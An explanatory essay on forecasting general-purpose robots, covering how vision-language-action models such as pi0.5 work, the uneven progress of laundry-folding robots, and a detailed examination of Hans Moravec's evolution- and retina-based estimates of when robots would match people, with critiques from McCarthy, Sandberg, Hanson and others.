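# How fast general-purpose robots might improve, and the evidence behind the forecasts

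## What is a general-purpose robot, and what exactly is being forecast?

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks in places not arranged for it, without engineers having to rebuild or reprogram it for each one. Robots have worked in factories for decades, but most of them do a single job in a single spot. People have long disagreed about how soon general-purpose robots might arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an influential, optimistic argument that machines could gain in decades the abilities that animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Judging whether he was right requires evidence about computers, training data, hardware and markets. It also requires defining what counts as a robot being able to do something, which forecasts have often left vague.

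### From the car factory to the unfamiliar kitchen

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Engineers program the movement in advance. The arm is precise because the factory places every frame in the same position. An arm that only replays a path would weld the wrong spot if the frame sat a few centimetres to the left.

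Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm that takes goods out of storage pods and stows them in compartments, handles much more variety, including books, bottles and bags of sweets, which each need a different grip. It works almost as fast as a person. But Amazon has arranged the workplace around it. Vulcan operates in a zone without people, can barely move from its place, and calls for a human worker when it can't handle an item. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that robots do this sort of warehouse work with over 99% reliability.

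A home has no such arrangement. A robot asked to clear up an unfamiliar kitchen has to work out which drawer to open and which object on the counter is the drying rack, then pick up wet plates, a cloth and a half-full glass without breaking or spilling anything. Nobody wants to retrain it whenever the owner buys new pans, so Rivière and Denain treat adaptation to new objects and layouts as the main obstacle for household robots. Some factories and warehouses can use robots that lack this ability.

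None of this requires a humanoid body. The humanoid shape is rarely the best one for industrial work, according to the same review. The case for it is stronger in homes, where stairs and cupboards suit human proportions, but a wheeled base with two arms can also do a lot there, and it stays upright if it loses power.

A humanoid body doesn't supply that ability either. Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a party in October 2024, but people were apparently controlling them remotely, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed backflips on stage in February 2026 without remote control, but backflips involve no objects, only a floor that "doesn't do anything," as Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter.

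His remark fits the usual division of robot skills into manipulation, which means grasping, moving, joining or reshaping objects, and navigation, which means getting the robot from place to place. Navigation tolerates larger errors, since a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Manipulation also involves contact forces, and a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water respond differently to the same squeeze.

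Teleoperation is when a person controls a robot remotely. Developers use it to record training data, and some companies have also used it in demonstrations, so a video of a robot doing a chore does not by itself prove that software was controlling it.

Generalisation is success with objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were absent from the training data. A robot may generalise in one of these ways but not in another. Pete Florence, head of the robot company Generalist, told Understanding AI that his company had basically solved the problem of new backgrounds. He was less sure that a robot that had learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip could do the same with a backpack that has buckles.

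Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed without human help. It matters more as chores get longer. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes a ten-step chore only about 60% of the time.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Rivière and Denain report that every leading company attempting the harder household and industrial tasks now uses a robot foundation model. Such a model is a large neural network that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to robot tasks. A common type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) built one at the company Physical Intelligence and describe it from start to finish in *π0.5*.

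They began with a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text from the web. It could identify a drying rack in a photograph but could not move an arm. In the next stage, pretraining, they used about 400 hours of examples from wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes. The other 97.6% of the examples in this phase came from stationary arms in other homes, laboratory robots of various shapes, and captioned pictures and questions from the web.

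The network learns from the robot recordings by imitation. Each training example pairs what the cameras and joint sensors register (*o*) and the instruction (*ℓ*) with the short run of movements, or "chunk", that the recorded robot made next (*a*). Training adjusts the network to raise the average of log P(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*), the log of the probability it assigns to the recorded movements. During pretraining, the developers encode movements as discrete symbols, much like words, so that the network can learn them by predicting the next symbol, as language models do.

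A second stage then specialised the model for work in homes. It used successful household recordings and sessions in which people coached a robot through a chore by telling it what to do next. The developers also added a smaller network that produces smooth, continuous movements by a method called flow matching. Training blends a recorded chunk *A* with random noise *ε* to give (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*, where *τ* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps, ten for π0.5, until it reaches a usable chunk.

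For a difficult new task, developers usually add fine-tuning, which is further training on data from that task alone. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who published a list of challenge tasks for humanoids in 2025, described the procedure in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A person teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the recordings. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to get a robot to turn a sock inside out.

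Running the finished model takes two steps. Given "put the dishes in the sink", π0.5 first writes itself a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates movements for that subtask. With *s* for the subtask, the model's output divides as

P(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = P(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*) × P(*a* | *o*, *s*).

The movements go to the motors as 50 target positions a second, and simple controllers drive the joints towards them. No separate program plans the path or checks for collisions.

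The network is too slow to run again for every command. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), which enlarges the design to 552 billion parameters, the main network runs once per chunk of commands, and the robot then carries them out in sequence. *AdaVLA* (2026) reports that one full pass of π0.5 takes 0.95 seconds on a small computer of the kind that fits inside a robot. At 50 commands a second, the robot carries out about 48 commands in that time. If a mug slips meanwhile, the commands already in the queue don't change in response. In June 2025, Physical Intelligence published a method for keeping movements precise despite such delays.

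### Four forecasts that sound like one

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and loose items in drawers. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that moved half the dishes earned about 50%. The results are strong evidence that a robot can work in a new place, but weaker evidence of how often it would finish a job. Rivière and Denain note that the robot often fails on its first try.

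A forecast that "robots will tidy homes by 2030" could mean that a robot will do it once for a camera, that a robot will do it reliably day after day without help, or that a robot will do it in a home and with objects it did not train on. It could also mean that companies will have sold or deployed robots to do this, with customers paying for regular work.

Progress on one of these does not necessarily bring progress on the others. Physical Intelligence astonished Holson by demonstrating 10 of his 15 tasks within three and a half months of his challenge, including peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. But the robots succeeded only 52% of the time, and on nearly all the tasks they took four to ten times as long as a person. The company has worked on reliability separately. Seven months after π0.5, which it presented as an advance in generalisation, it announced a training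 method meant to raise success rates and throughput. Deployment may take longer still. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology reach a deployed robot less than ten years after its laboratory demonstration.

Investment in humanoid robots can grow before the robots find paying uses. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains how an earlier forecast merged separate questions. State of AI had expected investment to fall because humanoids had not found paying uses. Those doubts about paying uses may yet prove correct, but investment roughly doubled, to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI now recommends that a robot forecast specify whether it concerns technical capability, repeat deployment, the economics of each unit, or investors' appetite.

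Expert surveys are usually about capability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when various tasks, including folding laundry, would become "feasible". They defined a feasible task as one that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve in under a year if it chose to. A laboratory could meet that standard without any household using a robot to fold laundry.

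### Laundry, 2010 to 2026

Laundry shows that a robot can achieve some of the four without the others. In 2010 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had a two-armed robot fold towels of sizes and materials it had never handled, and it succeeded in all 50 trials, according to *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (2010). Loosely interpreted, that was three of the four at once, but the robot was folding towels in a laboratory, and it was extremely slow. Pieter Abbeel, one of the team's leaders, recalled in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) that it might need five minutes to find one corner before starting on the next. His group later cut the time per towel from 20 minutes to a minute and a half.

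Companies tried to sell laundry robots well before the technology was ready. FoldiMate showed a prototype in 2019 with an expected price of $980. Michigan Public's *The fastest ever laundry-folding robot is here* (2022) reported that FoldiMate's website was down and its only competitor was bankrupt. The same article describes SpeedFolding, a research system that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour with a 93% success rate and had some ability to handle unfamiliar clothes. Earlier robots folded three to six garments an hour. A robot like the one the researchers used cost $58,000.

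By February 2026, robots were folding laundry for paying customers, but only a narrow range of items. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% of the towels meeting quality standards. Physical Intelligence's system handled more varied laundry. It folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and its reported success rates were 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items like jeans. Most of these figures come from the companies. No robot was yet folding the full range of ordinary clothes commercially.

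Weave Robotics was nevertheless selling a laundry-folding robot for homes that month, offering its Isaac 0 to customers around San Francisco for $7,999, or $450 a month. It folds a load in 30 to 90 minutes, but according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*, a remote operator takes over for trousers, underwear and pillow cases, and makes corrections of five to ten seconds on other items. KTVU's *San Francisco tech company debuts laundry-folding robot* adds that it cannot fold large blankets or bedsheets. Whether a household laundry robot arrived in early 2026 therefore depends on whether the test is being on sale or working without human help.

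Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports that late in 2026 the French company Gobano Robotics claimed to have completed an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. Sixteen years after the Berkeley experiment, the strongest claims of reliability were still for robots that fold towels and napkins.

### What forecasters have to go on

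Grace and colleagues observe that there is no established method for judging the future of AI, so forecasters combine several noisy methods. Robot forecasts usually draw on the following materials.

An analogy with evolution can suggest which skills are hard, and perhaps how much faster engineering moves than natural selection, but estimating a date from it requires further assumptions. Trends in computing can show when a given amount of processing power will become affordable, but not that anyone will know how to use it. Scaling laws, the formulas researchers use to summarise training-data curves, can show how quickly a model's errors shrink as its training data grow, at least on the tasks they measured.

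A demonstration proves that a robot can do a task under the conditions shown. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that the robot can generalise in ways the demonstration does not explicitly test. Independent tests would provide more evidence, but they need costly hardware and somebody to reset the scene after each trial. They can also be gamed. For example, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the newsletter It Can Think, describes teams that volunteered to judge robot models for a public ranking and often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

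Prices and shipments can show what makers can build and what buyers will pay for, but an Isaac 0 would count as a sale no matter how often its remote operators stepped in. State of AI therefore looks for renewed contracts, hours of use and how often people intervene.

Expert judgement can draw on knowledge that trend curves don't contain, but the answers depend on exactly what is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence using only non-physical tasks, so its dates are not robot forecasts. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined answers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047. For a similar-sounding question about every occupation, the date was 2116.

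## Why did Hans Moravec expect robots to develop millions of times faster than animals?

For his doctorate at Stanford in the 1970s, Hans Moravec programmed the Cart, a wheeled robot the size of a card table with a television camera on it. A large computer steered it by radio. By 1980 the Cart could get through an obstacle course, but it took five hours to travel 30 metres, which Moravec blamed on the computer. Over the next quarter of a century, most of it spent at Carnegie Mellon University, he argued that computers were retracing the growth of animal nervous systems about ten million times faster than evolution had, and that robots would match people by around 2050.

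The argument compares two growth rates, so it estimates how fast robots would develop but not when they would reach a particular level of ability. For that, Moravec also needed to know how far computers had already come, which he worked out from the retina.

### Fifteen million years against one or two

In the slides for a talk, *Robots* (2000), Moravec wrote that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, the rapid spread of complex animals that he dated to 550 million years ago. Robot controllers double in processing power every year or two, which is 7.5 to 15 million times faster. At these rates, the largest nervous systems doubled about 37 times in 550 million years, and robot controllers would double as many times in 37 to 73 years.

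Thirty-seven doublings multiply the starting size by roughly 100 billion, which is also Moravec's figure for the number of neurons in a human brain. So the 15-million-year figure fits only if the series starts from a single neuron. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), which gives a fuller account, starts from worm-like animals with a few hundred neurons. Going from 300 neurons to 100 billion takes 28 doublings, or one about every 20 million years. Machines would need 28 to 57 years for the same number of doublings, so they would still develop millions of times faster.

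In the same essay, he compared the sizes of large nervous systems with the memories of large computers, matching one bit of memory to one neuron.

| Animals | Neurons | Years ago | Computers with a similar number of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm-like animals | a few hundred | 570 million | 1940 |
| Earliest vertebrates | 100,000 | 470 million | 1955 |
| Amphibians | a few million | 370 million | 1965 |
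| Small mammals | several hundred million | 220 million | 1985 |
| Early primates | several billion | under 65 million | 1995 |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 million | 2000 |

Between the first row and the last, animals took 540 million years and computers took 60 years, a ratio of nine million to one. Moravec rounded this to a decade of computing for every hundred million years of evolution. But animal brains grew unevenly. By his own account, some dinosaurs had several billion neurons 220 million years ago and early primates later had no more, so the maximum neuron count hardly rose for about 150 million years.

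One bit per neuron is an arbitrary conversion, as Moravec acknowledged. A different conversion would shift the whole series without changing its slope, so the slope does not show when machines will match a particular animal. Counted from the relay computers of 1940, the 37 to 73 years would end between 1977 and 2013. Moravec likened the first computer-controlled mobile robots, in 1970, to the first animals with nervous systems, and counted from then, the period would end between 2007 and 2043.

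Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, tried a version based on the robots themselves. Animals with brains as capable as a guppy's appeared perhaps 200 million years after the first nervous systems, and self-contained robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that pace, robots would cover the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry in about 35 years, by 2038. Moravec stated that this estimate depends on evolutionary time being a rough guide to engineering difficulty.

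Moravec expected engineers to keep up this pace because, in his account, evolution ran its experiments at a fairly steady rate and brains still grew exponentially. A steady engineering effort should do the same for robots. He thought great theories would be helpful but unnecessary, since evolution reached intelligence without them, in small steps through a chain of animals that each had to survive, and engineers can also copy those animals.

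Moravec had sketched this reasoning much earlier in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), which pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra with a simple net of nerves, yet an octopus can work out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. Crows can recognize the number of objects in a group of up to seven without counting, while people can do this for only three or four. Moravec reasoned that if blind trial and error had produced intelligence several times, it could not be as hard to build as people assumed.

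The same essay explains why small steps are quick. Searching for the best arrangement of many parts all at once takes time that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a designer builds small assemblies and then joins them into larger ones, the exponential growth is confined to each step, and the total effort rises only in proportion to the number of steps. The result is clumsier than the best possible design, but the designer reaches it much sooner.

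### From a patch of retina to a whole brain

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does some image processing of its own. It detects edges and movement, and researchers had written robot-vision programs that do the same job. That gave Moravec a way to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, takes a million small patches of the image, each with its own fibre in the optic nerve, and reckons that the retina processes each patch about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so

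1,000,000 patches × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second.

In the unit he used, millions of instructions per second (MIPS), the retina is worth 1,000 MIPS. The human brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by weight instead. Only about 0.02 grams of the retina process images, since most of its thickness is light-sensing cells, and the brain weighs 75,000 times as much as this tissue. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

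In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) put the brain at ten trillion operations a second, a tenth of his later figure. He had multiplied the retina's billion operations a second by the ratio of brain neurons to retinal neurons, rather than by the ratio of brain volume to retina volume. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so counting neurons gives a lower estimate than measuring volume. Moravec defended the switch to volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He expected evolution to pack in as much computation as possible per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells.

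These figures are for reproducing what nerve tissue does, and simulating its cells would take more computing power. Dividing a hundred trillion instructions a second among 100 billion neurons gives each only 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time.

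Moravec used chess as a rough check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec calculated that Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

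The journal published *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which contains responses from Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Dan Clemmensen, and Moravec's replies. Sandberg doubted that the retina is a fair sample of the brain. The retina is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that could compute much more. He made a rough estimate from the connections between small columns of cortical cells. Assuming 10¹⁴ links, 100 pulses a second on each and one instruction per pulse, he got 10¹⁶ instructions a second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Sandberg also thought that using a neuron count would raise Moravec's estimate. This seems to be a mistake, because by Sandberg's numbers the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and multiplying by that ratio instead of Moravec's 100,000 lowers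 the estimate.

Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical but thought this could make his estimate for the brain either too high or too low. Evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computation into the retina, because vision matters so much to survival and the retina has to be so thin. His estimate would then be too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't need to be transparent, so evolution may have been free to find better designs there, which would make the estimate too low.

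More than twenty years later, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder interested in the timing of AI. In a summary, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second (arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point) would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. This is only about ten times Moravec's figure, though the comparison is loose because Moravec counted instructions, which are a different unit. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) argued for a far higher number, about 10²¹, and believed that computers would not reach it this century.

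### How much an error would matter

If computing keeps getting cheaper exponentially, even a bad estimate of the brain moves the date by a modest amount. An estimate that is ten times too low costs 3.3 extra doublings, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about ten. One that is a thousand times too low costs ten. Moravec reported that the capacity of computers had doubled every 24 months in the decades after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The delays at those three speeds would be:

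| True requirement compared with Moravec's | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher (Carlsmith) | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times higher | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10 million times higher (Dettmers) | 23 years | 35 years | 47 years |

If the estimate is too high, the hardware arrives earlier by the same amounts. Someone who accepts that prices will keep falling can therefore be very unsure about the brain's computing power and still expect the hardware within a lifetime. The trend matters more than the estimate, because if prices stop falling too soon, the hardware will never reach the target price under any of the estimates in the table.

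For a while, computing prices fell faster than some followers of Moravec expected. A writer for the Foresight Institute (2009) had predicted that a machine on Moravec's scale would cost $1,000 around 2020. In 2009 he found that graphics chips already offered a couple of trillion operations a second for about $500, so Moravec's 100 trillion would have cost about $25,000.

### Thirty years of revisions

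Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed how his own forecasts had changed.

| When he made the forecast | Operations a second for a human brain | Machine and money assumed | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked chips, an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | a supercomputer, with effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
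| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

The first estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain came from comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. AI researchers then had machines that did about a million operations a second, so Moravec's colleagues found a target of a trillion horribly pessimistic. Moravec was optimistic because transistor prices had been falling a hundredfold every decade. His essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) assumed an even faster decline, with the new mass market for microprocessors cutting the cost of computing a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. At that rate, a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power within a decade.

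By the end of the 1970s Moravec could see that no government would pay for an Apollo project in AI, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely. He then redid the calculation from the retina and asked when the hardware would be cheap enough for ordinary buyers. In the late 1990s he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the target price of the machine tenfold, so the forecast now required a hundred times more computing power per dollar. The date stayed at about 2030 because new data showed that computing costs were falling faster than before.

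Most of the slippage in the forecast between 1974 and the late 1990s came from assuming a smaller budget. Raising the brain estimate from 1 trillion to 100 trillion adds 6.6 doublings, or ten years at 18 months each. Cutting the budget from about $3 billion to $1,000 adds 21.5 doublings, or 32 years. Adding both to 1984 gives 2026, close to the date Moravec had reached.

Moravec had a good economic reason to insist on a cheap machine. He estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were within a factor of a hundred of the human brain's power. But nobody would use one to simulate a person when millions of people were available to do the work for less. He made the same point about mobile robots. Supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour, while a robot's computer could at best replace a driver earning perhaps $10 an hour.

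### Four generations of universal robots

Moravec placed existing robots on the same animal scale. Elsie, an electronic "tortoise" that the psychologist William Grey Walter built around 1950, had two vacuum tubes and circled a lighted hutch until its battery ran low, then went in to recharge. Moravec compared it with bacteria. The Hopkins Beast of the early 1960s used several dozen transistors to cruise white corridors and plug itself into wall sockets, much as a single-celled paramecium hunts its food. He ranked the Cart of 1980 with slugs, the corridor-mapping robots of the early 1990s with insects or the tiniest fish, and the three-dimensional mapping programs of 2000 with guppies.

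The robots resembled animals partly in how they failed. Industrial robots with about 10 MIPS got lost when somebody moved a bar code or blocked a corridor, rather like ants when something breaks their scent trail. But these comparisons are about navigation. None of the robots Moravec ranked this way after 1970 earned its place through skill with its hands, and most had no hands.

Moravec next wanted a universal robot, a mass-produced machine that would run different application programs for different chores, as a personal computer does for different kinds of data. He expected four generations of these robots.

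| Generation | What it could do | Animal | MIPS (2003 version) | Date given in 1991 | Date given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | follow fixed programs | lizard | 10,000 | 2000–2010 | perhaps 2020 |
| Second | learn from reward and punishment | mouse | 300,000 | 2010–2020 | about 2033 |
| Third | rehearse tasks in a simulated world | monkey | 10 million | 2020–2030 | about 2043 |
| Fourth | abstract and reason | human | 300 million | 2030–2040 | about 2053 |

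Moravec illustrated the differences between robot generations with the example of a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot, which he said has "the personality of a washing machine", keeps banging its elbow on a cabinet while chopping the beef. The owner can move the robot or ask the software company for a fix.

Second-generation robots have alternatives at every step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each alternative has a numerical weight. Separate programs detect trouble or success. A collision lowers the weights of the robot's recent choices, and finishing a job efficiently raises them. If chopping with one hand causes enough collisions, the robot switches to the other. It could also learn new tasks from an owner who says "good" and "bad", but slowly, as a small mammal does.

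Before cooking, a third-generation robot runs through the recipe many times in a software model of the kitchen and updates the same weights whenever its simulated elbow hits a cabinet. Moravec thought this would be the laborious generation to build, because the model has to contain much that the robot can't see, such as what kitchen counters usually hold and how hard to turn a tap. Later versions of the plan add the names, values and uses of things, and people's beliefs and preferences. He expected the work to occupy thousands of programmers and many robots gathering experience.

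After that, he expected human abilities to follow without another long period of development, because half the work was already under way in AI research. Programs had been proving theorems since the 1950s, and in narrow fields they reasoned almost as well as people. But their symbols had no connection to the world. A medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, since it had no model of bicycles, people or disease. It also could not use a robot's camera images directly, because they contained too much data and too much noise. A third-generation robot's simulator would turn the images into simple facts, such as "there is a knife on the counter", and turn the program's conclusions into actions.

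The fourth generation would therefore join two existing technologies. Moravec modeled the combination on a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter wrote at IBM in 1959, which checked a statement against particular diagrams before trying to prove it in general. A robot could check its ideas about a kitchen against its simulator in the same way. In 1991 Moravec estimated that the reasoning programs would by then have had another 40 years of development and computers a million times faster, so he expected them to be "quite superhuman".

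Each generation of robots would have to pay for itself. Moravec planned to start with a basketball-sized "navigation head" covered in cameras, which factories could fit to vehicles they already owned. The income and experience would lead to home vacuum cleaners, then to cleaning machines with arms, then to universal robots, and each success would attract more engineers and investment. He knew from experience that the first customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs, but forgave a failure after six months without a mishap.

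In 1991 Moravec expected the first universal robot between 2000 and 2010, in 1999 by 2010, and in 2003 by 2020. Across those forecasts, his estimate of the computing power it needed rose from 1,000 to 5,000 to 10,000 MIPS. A later edition of the slides, Moravec's *Robots*, adds an intermediate machine for 2015, a utility robot with arms and the inflexible skills of a frog. The 2003 schedule is also cautious compared with his remarks on computing. Its steps from lizard to human need computing power to double only about every two years, while he reported that power for a given price was doubling every year.

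### Power or theory

All of these dates assume that ability follows computing power. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), an extract Moravec put online, opens with the claim that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. His main evidence was that robots hardly improved between 1960 and 1990, while a typical AI program continued to run at about 1 MIPS. The power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold in that period, but AI researchers had less and less money and used the gains to get cheaper and more numerous machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and robots began to map offices and drive across continents.

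Moravec could also point to computer vision, where each increase in computing power had made new tasks possible. One MIPS (a million instructions per second) was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. With 1,000 MIPS, robots had a coarse sense of three-dimensional space.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought the obstacle was theory. Moravec recalled McCarthy's joke that existing computers would be enough, given a few breakthroughs from "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy wrote in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that he saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He believed that existing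 computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

McCarthy's sharpest objection used Moravec's own numbers. He argued that a slow computer can do anything a fast one can, given enough time and memory. By Moravec's estimates, a full analysis of one large picture should have taken about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute force could solve vision, he should have been able to show it on a single image. McCarthy called the claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". Moravec kept that claim when he revised the argument two years later.

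Moravec's answer defends a weaker claim, that slow computers prevent people from finding the right program. His own vision software needed several minutes for each picture from the Cart, and he often had to process tens of pictures to find out whether a change had helped. He complained that he could not reasonably try ideas that would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower, because runs would have taken days or weeks. On this argument, theoretical progress depends on computing power. McCarthy partly agreed, allowing that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

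The difference still matters for forecasts, because the date when brain-equivalent computing becomes affordable predicts when capable robots will arrive only if McCarthy was wrong about theory. Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots with enough computing power to match the whole brain still could not perform some specific human or animal skill. He saw no evidence of such a skill in 1999, but no robot then had enough computing power to test this.

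Hanson, an economist, found a weak point in the evidence. Progress had kept pace with hardware in fields such as chess, vision and speech, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they already believed that computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was a program's knowledge, which faster chips would not obviously increase. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. Hanson asked whether the knowledge might then grow at a different rate from the computing power.

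Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power. In his toy model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. If all but ten were dismissed and the savings spent on supercomputers, the remaining ten would have enough in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in time, since many advances depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed and the cost of each.

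## What does the history of evolution show about how hard robot skills are?

Evolution produced animals that see, walk, climb and handle objects, and nobody designed them. Moravec concluded that such skills can't be extraordinarily hard to build, and that engineers could build them millions of times faster than they evolved. The history of life supports the first claim better than the second. It also suggests that physical skills may take longer to develop than reasoning, because animals moved around for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could reason about problems like chess.

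### The case for speed

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reduces the argument from evolution to two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if evolution could do that, people can probably do it too, before long. He concludes that people will build it unless a disaster or a deliberate decision stops them. They should be much quicker than evolution because they can plan and evolution can't. Chalmers also lists possible objections, including that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat.

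By "before long" he means within centuries. Unlike Moravec, he thought AI mainly lacked the right algorithms, so he considered hardware trends a poor basis for predicting when it would arrive.

Chalmers was writing about intelligence in general, but the argument applies at least as well to robot skills. Moravec pointed out that birds, bats and insects were flying long before people built aircraft, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. An animal that picks a berry without crushing it likewise shows that such manipulation is possible.

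Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why natural selection produces intelligence inefficiently. It favours traits that leave more offspring, and greater intelligence often doesn't help with that. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous place an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Fatal mutations also keep recurring, and much of the selection is for traits other than intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites. Engineers can avoid all these inefficiencies, and they can run a robot on electricity without reinventing the chemistry of the cell.

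Engineers can also spread an improvement immediately by copying a trained network to every robot of the same design. Genes spread more slowly. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to become common in a laboratory.

The size of the advantage is much harder to estimate. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time, ten times their estimate for insects alone, and that the computer would simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. That would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is, though the inputs they list seem to give 10³⁴ for the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform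 10¹⁶. At the rate computers were then improving, a century of progress would increase that by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

Avoiding evolution's waste would reduce the computing requirement, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They also considered letting the evolving creatures act through real robot bodies, which would avoid having to simulate a world. That might take millions of years, because nobody can speed up the real world.

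Without the rerun, a more general argument remains: blind search solved the problem, so it can't be all that hard, so engineers will solve it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the last step depends on how good engineers are, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

### Brooks's reading of the same history

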